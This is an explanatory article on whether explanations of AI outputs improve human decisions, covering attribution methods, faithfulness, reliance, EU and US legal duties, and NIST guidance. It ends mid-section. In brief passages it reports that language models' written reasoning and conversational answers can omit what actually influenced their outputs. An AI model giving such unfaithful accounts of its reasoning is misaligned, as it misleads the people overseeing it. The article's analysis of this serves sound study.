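# Do explanations of AI outputs improve human decisions? Requirements, human understanding and the experimental evidence

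## What is an explanation of an AI output, and what is it for?

An explanation of an AI output is information that accompanies the output and is meant to tell a person why the system produced it. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Banks, hospitals and courts use machine learning models that even specialists struggle to understand, and many laws and policy texts call for some account of the models' outputs. Much of the research is also motivated by the hope that a person who sees why a system gave its answer will decide better than a person who sees only the answer. This is an empirical claim that people have been testing for years. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on how people make decisions with AI help in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, and many of those papers tested explanations.

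Nearly all of this work studies AI-assisted decisions, in which a person sees an AI recommendation and makes the final choice. In an invented example, a loan officer is reviewing an application, and the bank's software puts the applicant's risk of default at 33%. A chart next to the figure starts from 20%, the average prediction across applicants, adds 12 percentage points for the applicant's debt and 6 for his short time in his current job, and subtracts 5 for his long account history (20 + 12 + 6 − 5 = 33). The officer can grant the loan, refuse it or ask for more documents.

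### The kinds of explanation

The officer's chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how far it moved the output up or down. One common way to get the numbers is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a result from game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP begins with the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, and tracks how that expectation moves as each fact comes in. The order of the facts can matter. Suppose that learning the debt first raises the expected risk from 20% to 30%, but that learning it after the job tenure raises it from 24% to 38%, because the model treats heavy debt as worse in someone newly hired. Debt adds 10 points in one order and 14 in the other, and SHAP takes the average, 12. Job tenure adds 4 or 8, so it gets 6.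 (Account history, in this example, takes off 5 whatever the order.)

The 12 points compare this applicant with one whose debt is unknown, not with one who has no debt, so paying off everything he owes might lower the prediction by more or less than 12 points. They also describe only the model, and are not evidence that debt causes default. A different attribution method can give different numbers for the same 33% prediction. LIME, an older method, fits a simple linear model to the software's behaviour near the case, and Lundberg and Lee showed that with its usual settings it does not recover the SHAP values.

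Instead of a chart, the software might show the officer a few past borrowers whose files resemble this one, and whether each repaid. According to Lai and colleagues, the usual way to pick them is to take the nearest neighbours in the numerical space where the model represents its inputs.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. For example, with less debt, an applicant's predicted risk would have fallen below the bank's limit. Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because a bank can give them without revealing how its model works. An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the application that would change the result. Huang and Grote (2026) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that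 what counts as a small change is contentious. Before the search can start, somebody has to choose a measure, which determines, for example, whether owing a few thousand less is a smaller change than spending another year in the same job.

Highlighted image regions are better suited to medicine than to lending. On a chest X-ray, a coloured patch can mark the area that influenced the model's prediction. Loan software could use such highlighting if it reads scanned documents, and might shade the part of a payslip that most influenced the prediction. Lai and colleagues suggest that highlighted image regions can be noisier and more confusing to people than highlighted words in a text.

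The last type of explanation is a written reason, such as "the applicant carries a lot of debt and has been in his job for only four months". A model may generate the sentence, or a human expert may have written it in advance for cases of this type.

A confidence score differs from all of these because it indicates how sure the model is without giving a reason. In the loan example, the 33% is an estimate of the applicant's chance of defaulting, not a confidence score. Uncertainty about that estimate would be shown as a range around it, say from 25% to 41%. If the software gave only a verdict, "will repay", a confidence score of 67% might appear next to it. Neither the range nor the 67% shows how debt or jobs affected the output. A low score can still usefully prompt the officer to go back to the file, provided the score itself is reliable; some deep learning models are prone to overconfidence.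 The literature does not always keep confidence and explanation fully separate, however. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, count the communication of uncertainty among the qualities that an explanation can have.

### Faithful, convincing, correct

The chart on the officer's screen could be clear and sensible but untrue. The much-cited *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which correctly describe how a system reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people but may not be faithful. Suppose the software relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, but the sentence about debt and job tenure came from a separate text generator trained on reasons loan officers had written in the past. The officer would find the sentence persuasive because a colleague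 would have written the same thing, but she would learn nothing about the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's output is wrong. Suppose a clerk has left on file a debt that the applicant paid off last year. The model uses the wrong figure and predicts too high a risk, and the chart accurately shows that debt added 12 points. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can also be convincing and objectively correct but unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. For example, the applicant may really be a poor risk because of his debts, while the model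 rated him one because of his postcode.

Faithful explanations can also look wrong. If the chart showed a long account history *raising* the risk, the officer might suspect a fault in the model, but the model might have found a real pattern that lenders overlook. Lai and colleagues describe this as a persistent difficulty whenever AI finds patterns that people do not already know, because people have to distinguish a surprising truth from a spurious correlation, and the explanation alone may not be enough to do so.

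How easily an explanation can be checked for faithfulness depends on the model. With a simple scoring formula, the officer could look at the whole calculation, and as Lundberg and Lee remark, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. No such view exists for a language model, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests can vary with the task and the model. The reasoning that language models write out often reads like a derivation of the answer, but according to *State over Tokens* (2025), it can leave out factors that affected the answer.

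In some experiments on human decisions, there is no model for the explanations to be faithful to. Lai and colleagues list studies in which the researchers made up the predictions and explanations by hand, to save technical work and control what participants saw. We can learn from such a study how people react to explanations of a certain form, but it is weaker evidence about the explanations that an existing method would produce.

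### What an explanation may be for

Suppose the officer refuses the loan. The applicant may want the refusal overturned. An auditor may want to know whether the software treats some group of applicants unfairly, and the developers may be looking for a bug. The officer had wanted help with the decision. All four might ask for "an explanation", but one that satisfies the applicant may be of little use to the others.

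Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the affected person has enough information to demand that it be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. The counterfactual "With less debt you would have got the loan" is good recourse but a weaker basis for contesting the refusal, because it identifies a change that would reverse the result rather than a mistake in the decision. If a clerk recorded the applicant's job tenure incorrectly, a counterfactual about debt won't reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation.

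Wachter and colleagues had been more hopeful. In their example, someone who learns that their application was refused because of low income can object that the lender's income data are inaccurate or incomplete. I think these positions conflict less than they seem to, because the explanation helps when it happens to name the faulty input, and the applicant can't control whether it does.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, so the applicant could check the effect of job tenure himself. Even a complete explanation of the outcome may not address what he disputes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that explaining an outcome differs from justifying it. The applicant may accept that debt drove the refusal but deny that a bank should weigh debt so heavily.

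Developers can use explanations to repair a model by comparing them across many cases. A developer who compares a thousand of these charts may notice that job tenure adds points whenever the field is blank, because the software reads a blank as zero. The attributions then help the bank improve its model, but this doesn't help the officer with an applicant whose field was filled in properly.

Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investing experience about what they would need from an explanation in different situations. Participants rated twelve qualities from 1 to 5. For auditing a model, faithfulness ranked first at 4.66 and completeness (covering everything the AI uses) ranked third at 4.28. For decision support, communicating uncertainty ranked first at 4.31 and completeness ranked tenth at 3.34, though faithfulness still scored 4.22. The sample was small,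 and people may be wrong about what would help them, but the ratings suggest that an explanation designed for an auditor could miss what a loan officer wants.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, which requires first defining the available actions, the possible states of the world and the payoff for each combination. They prove that a chart computed from an applicant's file and the model's prediction cannot improve the expected performance of an ideally rational loan officer who has both and knows how such files relate to defaults. The chart can rearrange or lose information but cannot add any. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, as everyone does. The chart may get a real officer to notice a debt she would have skimmed past, but it will not tell her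 anything about the applicant that was missing from the file.

In their medical example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, and the payoffs reward finding disease and penalise needless procedures. On hospital records and chest X-rays, an ideal reader who used all the information gained about 0.12 in expected payoff over one who ignored it, or roughly 25% of the baseline. Explanations alone produced a much smaller gain. Similar cases and counterfactual examples did better than LIME and SHAP, but even with the best explanations the physician would still have to read the patient's data.

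### Relying on the AI, well or badly

Suppose the software turns its 33% into a recommendation to refuse the loan. If the officer follows it but the applicant would have repaid, she has accepted a wrong output, which is called overreliance. If she grants the loan but he would have defaulted, she has rejected a correct output, which is called underreliance. A bank seldom finds out which of its refusals were mistakes, so experiments need cases with a known answer. Reliance in this sense is behaviour, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may have to rely on a system they distrust.

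Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that some researchers also require the person to be able to tell the two apart. This matters because an officer who accepts everything from software that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without judging anything. An experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was correct in 75% of trials, found a milder version of this problem. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The second interface led to more correct decisions overall because participants followed more advice and most of it was correct, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors.

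Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementary performance, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The paper describes an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This was augmentation but not complementary performance, because the AI alone was more accurate. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was complementary performance.

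Which of the two standards is right depends on the alternative. If the software could lawfully and safely decide alone, 69% hardly justifies the officer's time. If law, ethics or safety rules that out, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge may happen, the relevant comparison is with the unaided person.

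## What do laws and regulators require of an explanation?

Most of the main rules on AI explanations are about giving reasons, and many of them exist so that people can contest decisions and hold companies to account. In the United States, and often in the European Union, an applicant who is refused a loan has a legal right to some explanation of why. Other rules concern the people who work with the software, such as loan officers or doctors reading treatment recommendations. A company can meet a duty to give reasons by sending a text with the right contents, but to meet a duty to test the effect of those reasons, it would need evidence about what people decided after reading them.

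### What a refused applicant can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had long disagreed about how much information that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although the contract would have cost 10 euros a month and, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

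The Court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She was not entitled to the algorithm itself, and receiving it would not have been enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier.

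The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful. A persuasive text that misdescribed the agency's scoring would have broken the rule. The explanation must also enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the heading of *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling.

Checking whether the agency complied means comparing its explanation with its scoring procedure. If the agency objects that the procedure is a trade secret, a court or authority can review the information in private, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A judge could then check whether the explanation is faithful to the procedure, even if the customer never sees all the details. The Court did not require anyone to test whether ordinary customers understand the explanation.

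It is less clear that our loan applicant has this right, because an officer made the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to those "based solely on automated processing". The Court has read that condition broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering or ending a contract. Suppose the bank buys its 33% from a credit agency. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the applicant can probably demand an explanation from the agency. If she weighs the score against the rest of the file and often departs from it, his claim is weaker, so her careful review may leave him without a right to an explanation of the score.

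The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, whether or not a person took part in the decision. Anyone who is significantly affected by such a decision and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to explain that its software estimated a risk of default, that an officer considered the estimate, and why the bank then refused. To prove compliance, it would need a record of how it made the decision, including what the officer did with the estimate. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

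Much of the AI Act is not yet in force for such systems. An amending regulation of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the deadline for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Articles 13 and 14 are in that chapter, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay may not apply to it.

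American credit applicants already have a narrower right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice if the lender relied on a consumer report. JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials* describes Regulation B's sample form, which lists 23 reasons for denial and leaves space for another. A lender could simply tick the closest items on the list, which would be a problem if the form's drafters had not anticipated the true reason.

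The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on the reasons lenders must give when they refuse credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are so complex that they have trouble identifying those reasons. Under *Circular 2023-03* (2023), ticking items on the sample form is enough only if the items are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

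The duty to give specific reasons remains after the circulars' withdrawal because it comes from the statute and regulation they interpreted. The CDIA, a trade association of consumer reporting companies, quotes the official commentary to Regulation B, under which a lender must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. If the model counted an applicant's postcode against him, the notice must name the postcode. The American rule, like the European court, puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. An examiner checking a notice would compare the listed reasons with what drove the refusal, which is hard when different attribution methods can rank the same model's inputs differently.

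### A notice for the loan example

Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 25%, and our applicant's is 33%. In the United States, the notice's statement of reasons could be very short.

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are the amount of your existing debt and the short time you have been in your current job.

A European bank answering a request for an explanation would have to write more.

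> Our software estimated a 33% risk that you would not repay this loan. The average estimate for our applicants is 20%. The amount of your debt raised your estimate by 12 percentage points, the time you have been in your current job raised it by 6, and the length of your account history lowered it by 5. If your debt had been 8,000 euros lower and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 24%, below our limit of 25%. A loan officer reviewed your file together with this estimate and decided to refuse the loan.

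A lawyer would add details to both texts, such as the applicant's rights and where to complain. But if the texts describe the model and the procedure correctly, the bank could use either to make a good case that it has met its duty to explain.

Neither text would help the officer find out whether the software's estimate is accurate. Suppose the bank once ran a trial in which it lent to every applicant, so it knows who repaid. Of every 100 applicants with an estimate of 33%, perhaps 33 defaulted, or perhaps only 15 did. In the second case, the estimate is more than double the actual rate, and the bank should have accepted such applicants under its own limit. The bank would send the same notice in both cases because the model made the same calculation from the same file. The officer would need the trial results to tell the two cases apart, and no rule about reasons for applicants requires the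 bank to include them in the notice.

The applicant may get more out of the notice than the officer does. If a clerk has left a repaid debt on his file, the European text gives him a good reason to ask what amount the bank recorded and to send proof of repayment. The officer could read the file repeatedly without noticing the mistake. The notice might therefore lead to a better decision, because it reaches someone who knows things the bank doesn't. But it can't help him correct an error in an input it doesn't name, and an American notice is only required to name the principal reasons.

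These rules are meant to let the applicant object and to make the bank answer for its reasons, so it would be unfair to fault them for how little the officer learns. Even if research showed that notices had no effect on the quality of lending, an applicant would still have a claim to know why the bank turned him down.

### What the people making the decision need

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act cover the officer's side. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, how accurate the system is and when it may fail. If the system has tools for explaining individual outputs, the instructions must cover those too. The accuracy figures could be more useful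 to the officer than the chart, because they help the officer judge whether to believe the 33%. An authority could check most of these requirements from the system's documentation.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's output instead of checking it. So the EU's lawmakers foresaw that an officer might defer to the software, and they did not assume that an explanation alone would prevent this.

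However, awareness is a weak safeguard, because an officer could pass an exam on automation bias and still accept most of the software's wrong estimates. Whether the Act requires more than awareness depends largely on how strictly authorities interpret the word "effectively". Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the requirements of the same section, which include Article 14. A strict authority could argue that showing oversight to be effective requires checking how well overseers catch errors, and could ask for a study with real users. A provider could reply that it has tested the override button, written the instructions and described the risk of automation bias, and that the Act doesn't prescribe a user study or specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Both readings seem possible until these articles apply and somebody litigates them.

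US law on medical software, by contrast, offers lighter regulation in return for explanation. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Software that meets all the conditions is exempt from regulation as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rest, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software that analyses medical images fails another condition, so a chest X-ray tool could not qualify for the exemption even if it highlighted the correct part of the lung.

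The clinician should be able to review a description of the system as well as the reason for a particular recommendation. According to Frier Levitt, a health law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. If the developers had validated the software only on adults, a doctor treating a child could learn this from the description and would have reason to doubt the recommendation. She could not learn it from a list of the inputs that influenced the recommendation.

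The FDA issued the latest version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that the agency added two factors it will consider when judging whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation: how time-critical the decision is and how far the software automates it. This improves on a rule based only on the explanation's text, because a doctor with two minutes to act cannot review an explanation that takes ten minutes to read, even if it is complete and correct.

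Still, the legal test depends on what the software is *intended* to make possible. A company can argue its case from the design and labelling, without showing that doctors who use the product review its recommendations or reject bad ones, which experiments on clinicians have examined. If the software does count as a device, the FDA may expect human-factors testing, in which representative users work with the product to show that they can use it safely and effectively. Such tests can reveal that doctors misread a recommendation, but they do not normally compare doctors' accuracy with and without an explanation. The exemption therefore removes one possible occasion for testing users, even though the makers of exempt software claim that its users will think for themselves.

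### Evidence that human review works

Bank supervisors have recently become more interested in the person who reviews an AI's output. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. It is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the framework's language is largely permissive, with many sentences about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

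The framework is also aimed mainly at generative AI and autonomous agents. Separate guidance on model risk, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), covers conventional scoring models like the one in the loan example. If the bank replaced its model with a language model that wrote credit assessments for the officer, examiners could use the new framework, which lists AI-assisted underwriting as an example of high-risk use.

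Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists explainability as only one of seven factors that examiners can consider when placing an AI use in one of four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes this factor as whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal obligations such as adverse-action notices. The OCC is concerned here with the explanation the applicant will receive, and whether it helps the officer does not affect the risk tier.

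The OCC goes further on human review, saying that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an output and reject it, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the warning that human roles should not shrink to "a nominal click". National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that large numbers of approvals can also undermine oversight. An officer who had to approve 200 files in a morning would fall short of this standard even if every file came with an excellent explanation.

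In the framework's illustrative tiers, decision support with mandatory human approval can count as moderate risk, while a system that acts directly ranks higher. Banks therefore have an incentive to claim that a person checks the output, which gives supervisors a practical reason to examine such claims. Crowell & Moring advise that banks may need to substantiate them, and that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective.

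Such records are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a log shows that an officer approved 98 of 100 AI recommendations and overrode two. She did a perfect job if the system was wrong in only those two cases, but she let at least 18 errors through if it was wrong in 20. The log is the same in both cases, so an examiner who wants to judge her performance also needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

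The tests that National Law Review lists from the framework include adversarial tests, red-teaming (in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) and having a language model judge outputs. The list doesn't include a test of whether human reviewers catch mistakes, but the framework's structure allows for one. The OCC counts human review among the controls that may prevent unsafe actions, and it expects assurance work to provide evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask for evidence that human review is effective, although a bank without such evidence would not breach the framework for that reason alone.

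The bank could gather such evidence with a small trial. It could take 40 old applications whose outcomes it knows, including 10 where the software's recommendation was wrong, and give them to two similar groups of officers. One group would see the chart of reasons next to the recommendation, and the other would see only the recommendation. Suppose officers with the chart accepted seven of the ten wrong recommendations on average and officers without it accepted five. A single trial of this size would not settle the matter. But the bank would have reason to suspect that the chart was making its officers less careful, even though it could use the same chart to write a lawful notice to every applicant they refused.

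## What does NIST say about explanations and the people who read them?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance on AI that banks and other organisations can choose to follow. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and breaks each into outcomes for organisations to aim for. Most of these outcomes concern the AI system and the organisation that runs it. But in an appendix, and in two earlier reports, NIST considered the person who has to read an explanation and act on it.

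### Appendix C

Appendix C, on human-AI interaction, is less than two pages long and closer to a research agenda than a set of instructions. In it, NIST lists four issues that need more thought and study.

One is that organisations often need to define more clearly what the humans are there to do. An AI system can decide alone, pass a decision to a human expert, or give an opinion to a person who then decides. NIST notes that some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may need no human oversight. In the loan example, the officer might treat the 33% as a second opinion on a file she has read herself, or she might think her job is to confirm that the software ran properly and then sign. If the bank never told her which role she has, the recorded debts might go unchecked because she and the developers each assume the other checks them.

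NIST also warns that human and organisational biases enter at every stage, from the design of a system to its use. It says these biases aren't always harmful, but an opaque system may make them worse. Suppose the bank's officers used to refuse most applicants who had just changed jobs. The bank then has few records of how such people repay, so the model's estimates for them are based on little data. An officer who shares the earlier officers' suspicion of these applicants will see that job tenure added 6 points and may take this as independent confirmation.

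The results of combining people with AI vary, according to the appendix. In tasks that depend on perception, the AI can amplify human biases, making joint decisions more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. Organisations that account for this variation can instead get complementary performance. NIST gives no figures for either claim. Vaccaro and colleagues' tasks with fake hotel reviews and bird pictures are one example of how much the task can matter.

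NIST writes that people "derive meaning from AI system output and explanations in different ways", and attributes this to individual preferences, traits and skills. An officer who has studied statistics might read the 12 points for debt correctly. Her colleague might take them to mean that debt alone gives the applicant a 12% chance of defaulting. A third officer, who dislikes charts, might look only at the total. All three could be conscientious and still understand the same applicant differently. NIST does not say which traits or skills matter most, but psychologists have studied this question in experiments.

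At the end of the appendix, NIST calls for further studies of how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge AI output. It suggests collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in real use.

The reasons would improve on the log described earlier, which had 98 approvals and two overrides. If the officer wrote "applicant sent proof that he repaid this debt" next to one override and "seems trustworthy" next to the other, the bank would learn that its debt records need checking, and an examiner would see that one override rested on a fact the software lacked and the other on an impression. But the log still wouldn't show why she accepted the 98 recommendations, and any overreliance would be among those. To find it, the bank would have to ask someone else to re-examine a sample or, for the loans it granted, wait to see who repaid.

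### Explainable and interpretable

In the main text of the framework, NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which many researchers simply call explanation. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. NIST writes that explainability can answer "how" a system made a decision and interpretability can answer "why". For the refused applicant, the "how" is the arithmetic in the officer's chart. The "why" might be that he has a lot of debt and a new job, so a small setback could stop him repaying, and the bank doesn't accept that much risk.

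In the same section, NIST assumes, without defending the assumption, that people perceive negative risks because they can't make sense of a system's output or put it in context. That is surely the reason sometimes, but the software at the bank discussed earlier estimated a 33% chance of default for applicants of whom only 15% defaulted. An officer who distrusted that software would be right, and a clearer chart could talk her out of it. NIST likewise writes that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding. More confidence is good only if it is warranted, and NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

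Several of the framework's outcomes are relevant to the officer's work. The framework calls for an organisation to explain, validate and document its model and to interpret the output in context (MEASURE 2.9). The organisation also defines and assesses how the people who operate the system become proficient with it (MAP 3.4) and how humans oversee it (MAP 3.5), and has policies that set out who does what (GOVERN 3.2). These outcomes are very general, so NIST publishes a companion, the Playbook, with suggested actions for each.

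For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests testing explanations before deployment and asking users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Officers can say whether a chart is clear, but they are badly placed to assess its accuracy, and many will probably judge how plausible it is instead. NIST also suggests testing explanations for fidelity (faithfulness), consistency and robustness, and recommends using models that are explainable by nature, such as decision trees, where possible. For MEASURE 2.8, on transparency and accountability, it suggests trying explanations out on different audiences, including operators, decision makers and the people whose cases they decide, and keeping statistics on overrides.

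In its Playbook text on human proficiency (MAP 3.4), reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, NIST acknowledges that questions remain about how to configure humans and automation. A related list of actions for generative AI, in myctrl.tools' *Map 3*, includes a recommendation to test human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. This is sensible because evidence that a language model writes good credit assessments would not show that the bank's officers can recognise a bad one.

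### Four principles

The framework refers readers to two NIST reports from 2021 for more on explanations. In one of them, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose what a system should do if somebody intends or requires it to be explainable:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
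3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a chart of invented numbers would satisfy it. The other principles supply the standards.

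Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues mention developers who want to debug a model, regulators who want to know whether it meets the rules, and end users. They add that individuals within a group differ in knowledge, experience and psychology. They compare this with a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate, and friends and parents. What a person finds meaningful also changes with experience. The bank therefore can't establish once and for all that its chart is meaningful. The chart may be meaningful to a developer but not to the applicant, and an officer may need more help with it in her first week than a year later.

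Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. They let the required level of detail vary with the audience. A short notice that names debt and job tenure could be accurate enough for the applicant even though it leaves out his account history. The model's full equations would be more complete but of little use to him. This flexibility makes sense, but it leaves organisations unsure how to prove that they comply. Patrick Hall, who had discussed the matter with large credit lenders, complained in a comment on the draft that it offered no concrete way to assess explanation accuracy. He wrote that lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique, only to learn that regulators would not accept it or that it was inaccurate. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues write that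 researchers are still developing the metrics.

The principle of knowledge limits probably bears most directly on reliance. In the report's example, a system that identifies birds responds to a picture of an apple that it can't find a bird, and to a blurred picture of a bird that the quality is too low to name the species. Loan software could similarly withhold an estimate for a self-employed applicant if its developers had trained it only on employees. The officer would then know to decide without it. She can't get that warning from the chart, because the points would add up in the same way for someone unlike anyone in the training data. But the software has to detect the unfamiliar case, and a model prone to overconfidence may not.

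Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanations by how much the reader can interact with them. In their terms, the officer's chart is declarative because it answers one fixed question. If the system let her choose which factors to examine, the interaction would be one-way. In a two-way interaction, she and the system could question each other, but Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no such system. Language models can now hold such a conversation, but their answers, like their written reasoning, may leave out what influenced the output.

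Phillips and colleagues also review how well explanations given by people meet the same four principles. They argue that we may expect different things of humans and machines, but that we need a baseline for comparing them. By these principles, when the loan officer refuses an applicant, she should be able to give the actual reason for her decision in terms the applicant understands. She should also recognise the files that are beyond her competence. An auditor who finds the software's chart unfaithful should ask whether the loan officer's account of her decisions is any more faithful.

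Phillips and colleagues are more optimistic about decisions than their argument warrants. They write that an accurate explanation can help a face examiner, who judges whether two pictures show the same person, and that an inaccurate one could lead to a wrong decision. But an accurate explanation could also lead to a wrong decision. If an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers and its explanation accurately lists the eyes as the basis for the match, the examiner might look at the eyes, agree that they are similar, and accept the false match. Phillips and colleagues state that their four principles do not cover how people use a system after deployment, so applying them wouldn't show how often this happens.

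### Gist and verbatim memory

The other 2021 report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), is about how people turn a system's output into a decision. It builds on fuzzy-trace theory, the psychological theory that people store information at several levels of precision at once. An officer who reads the software's estimate forms both a verbatim representation, which keeps the detail ("33%"), and a gist, which keeps the meaning ("there's a real chance he won't repay"). When deciding, people prefer to use the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

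A good gist requires background knowledge. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a computer scientist compares hypothetical programs that detect malicious behaviour online, in data where half the cases are malicious. A program that is right 52.4% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss. A program that is right only 26.7% of the time is far more useful, because reversing all its answers makes them right 73.3% of the time. A novice who compared only the raw numbers would prefer the first program.

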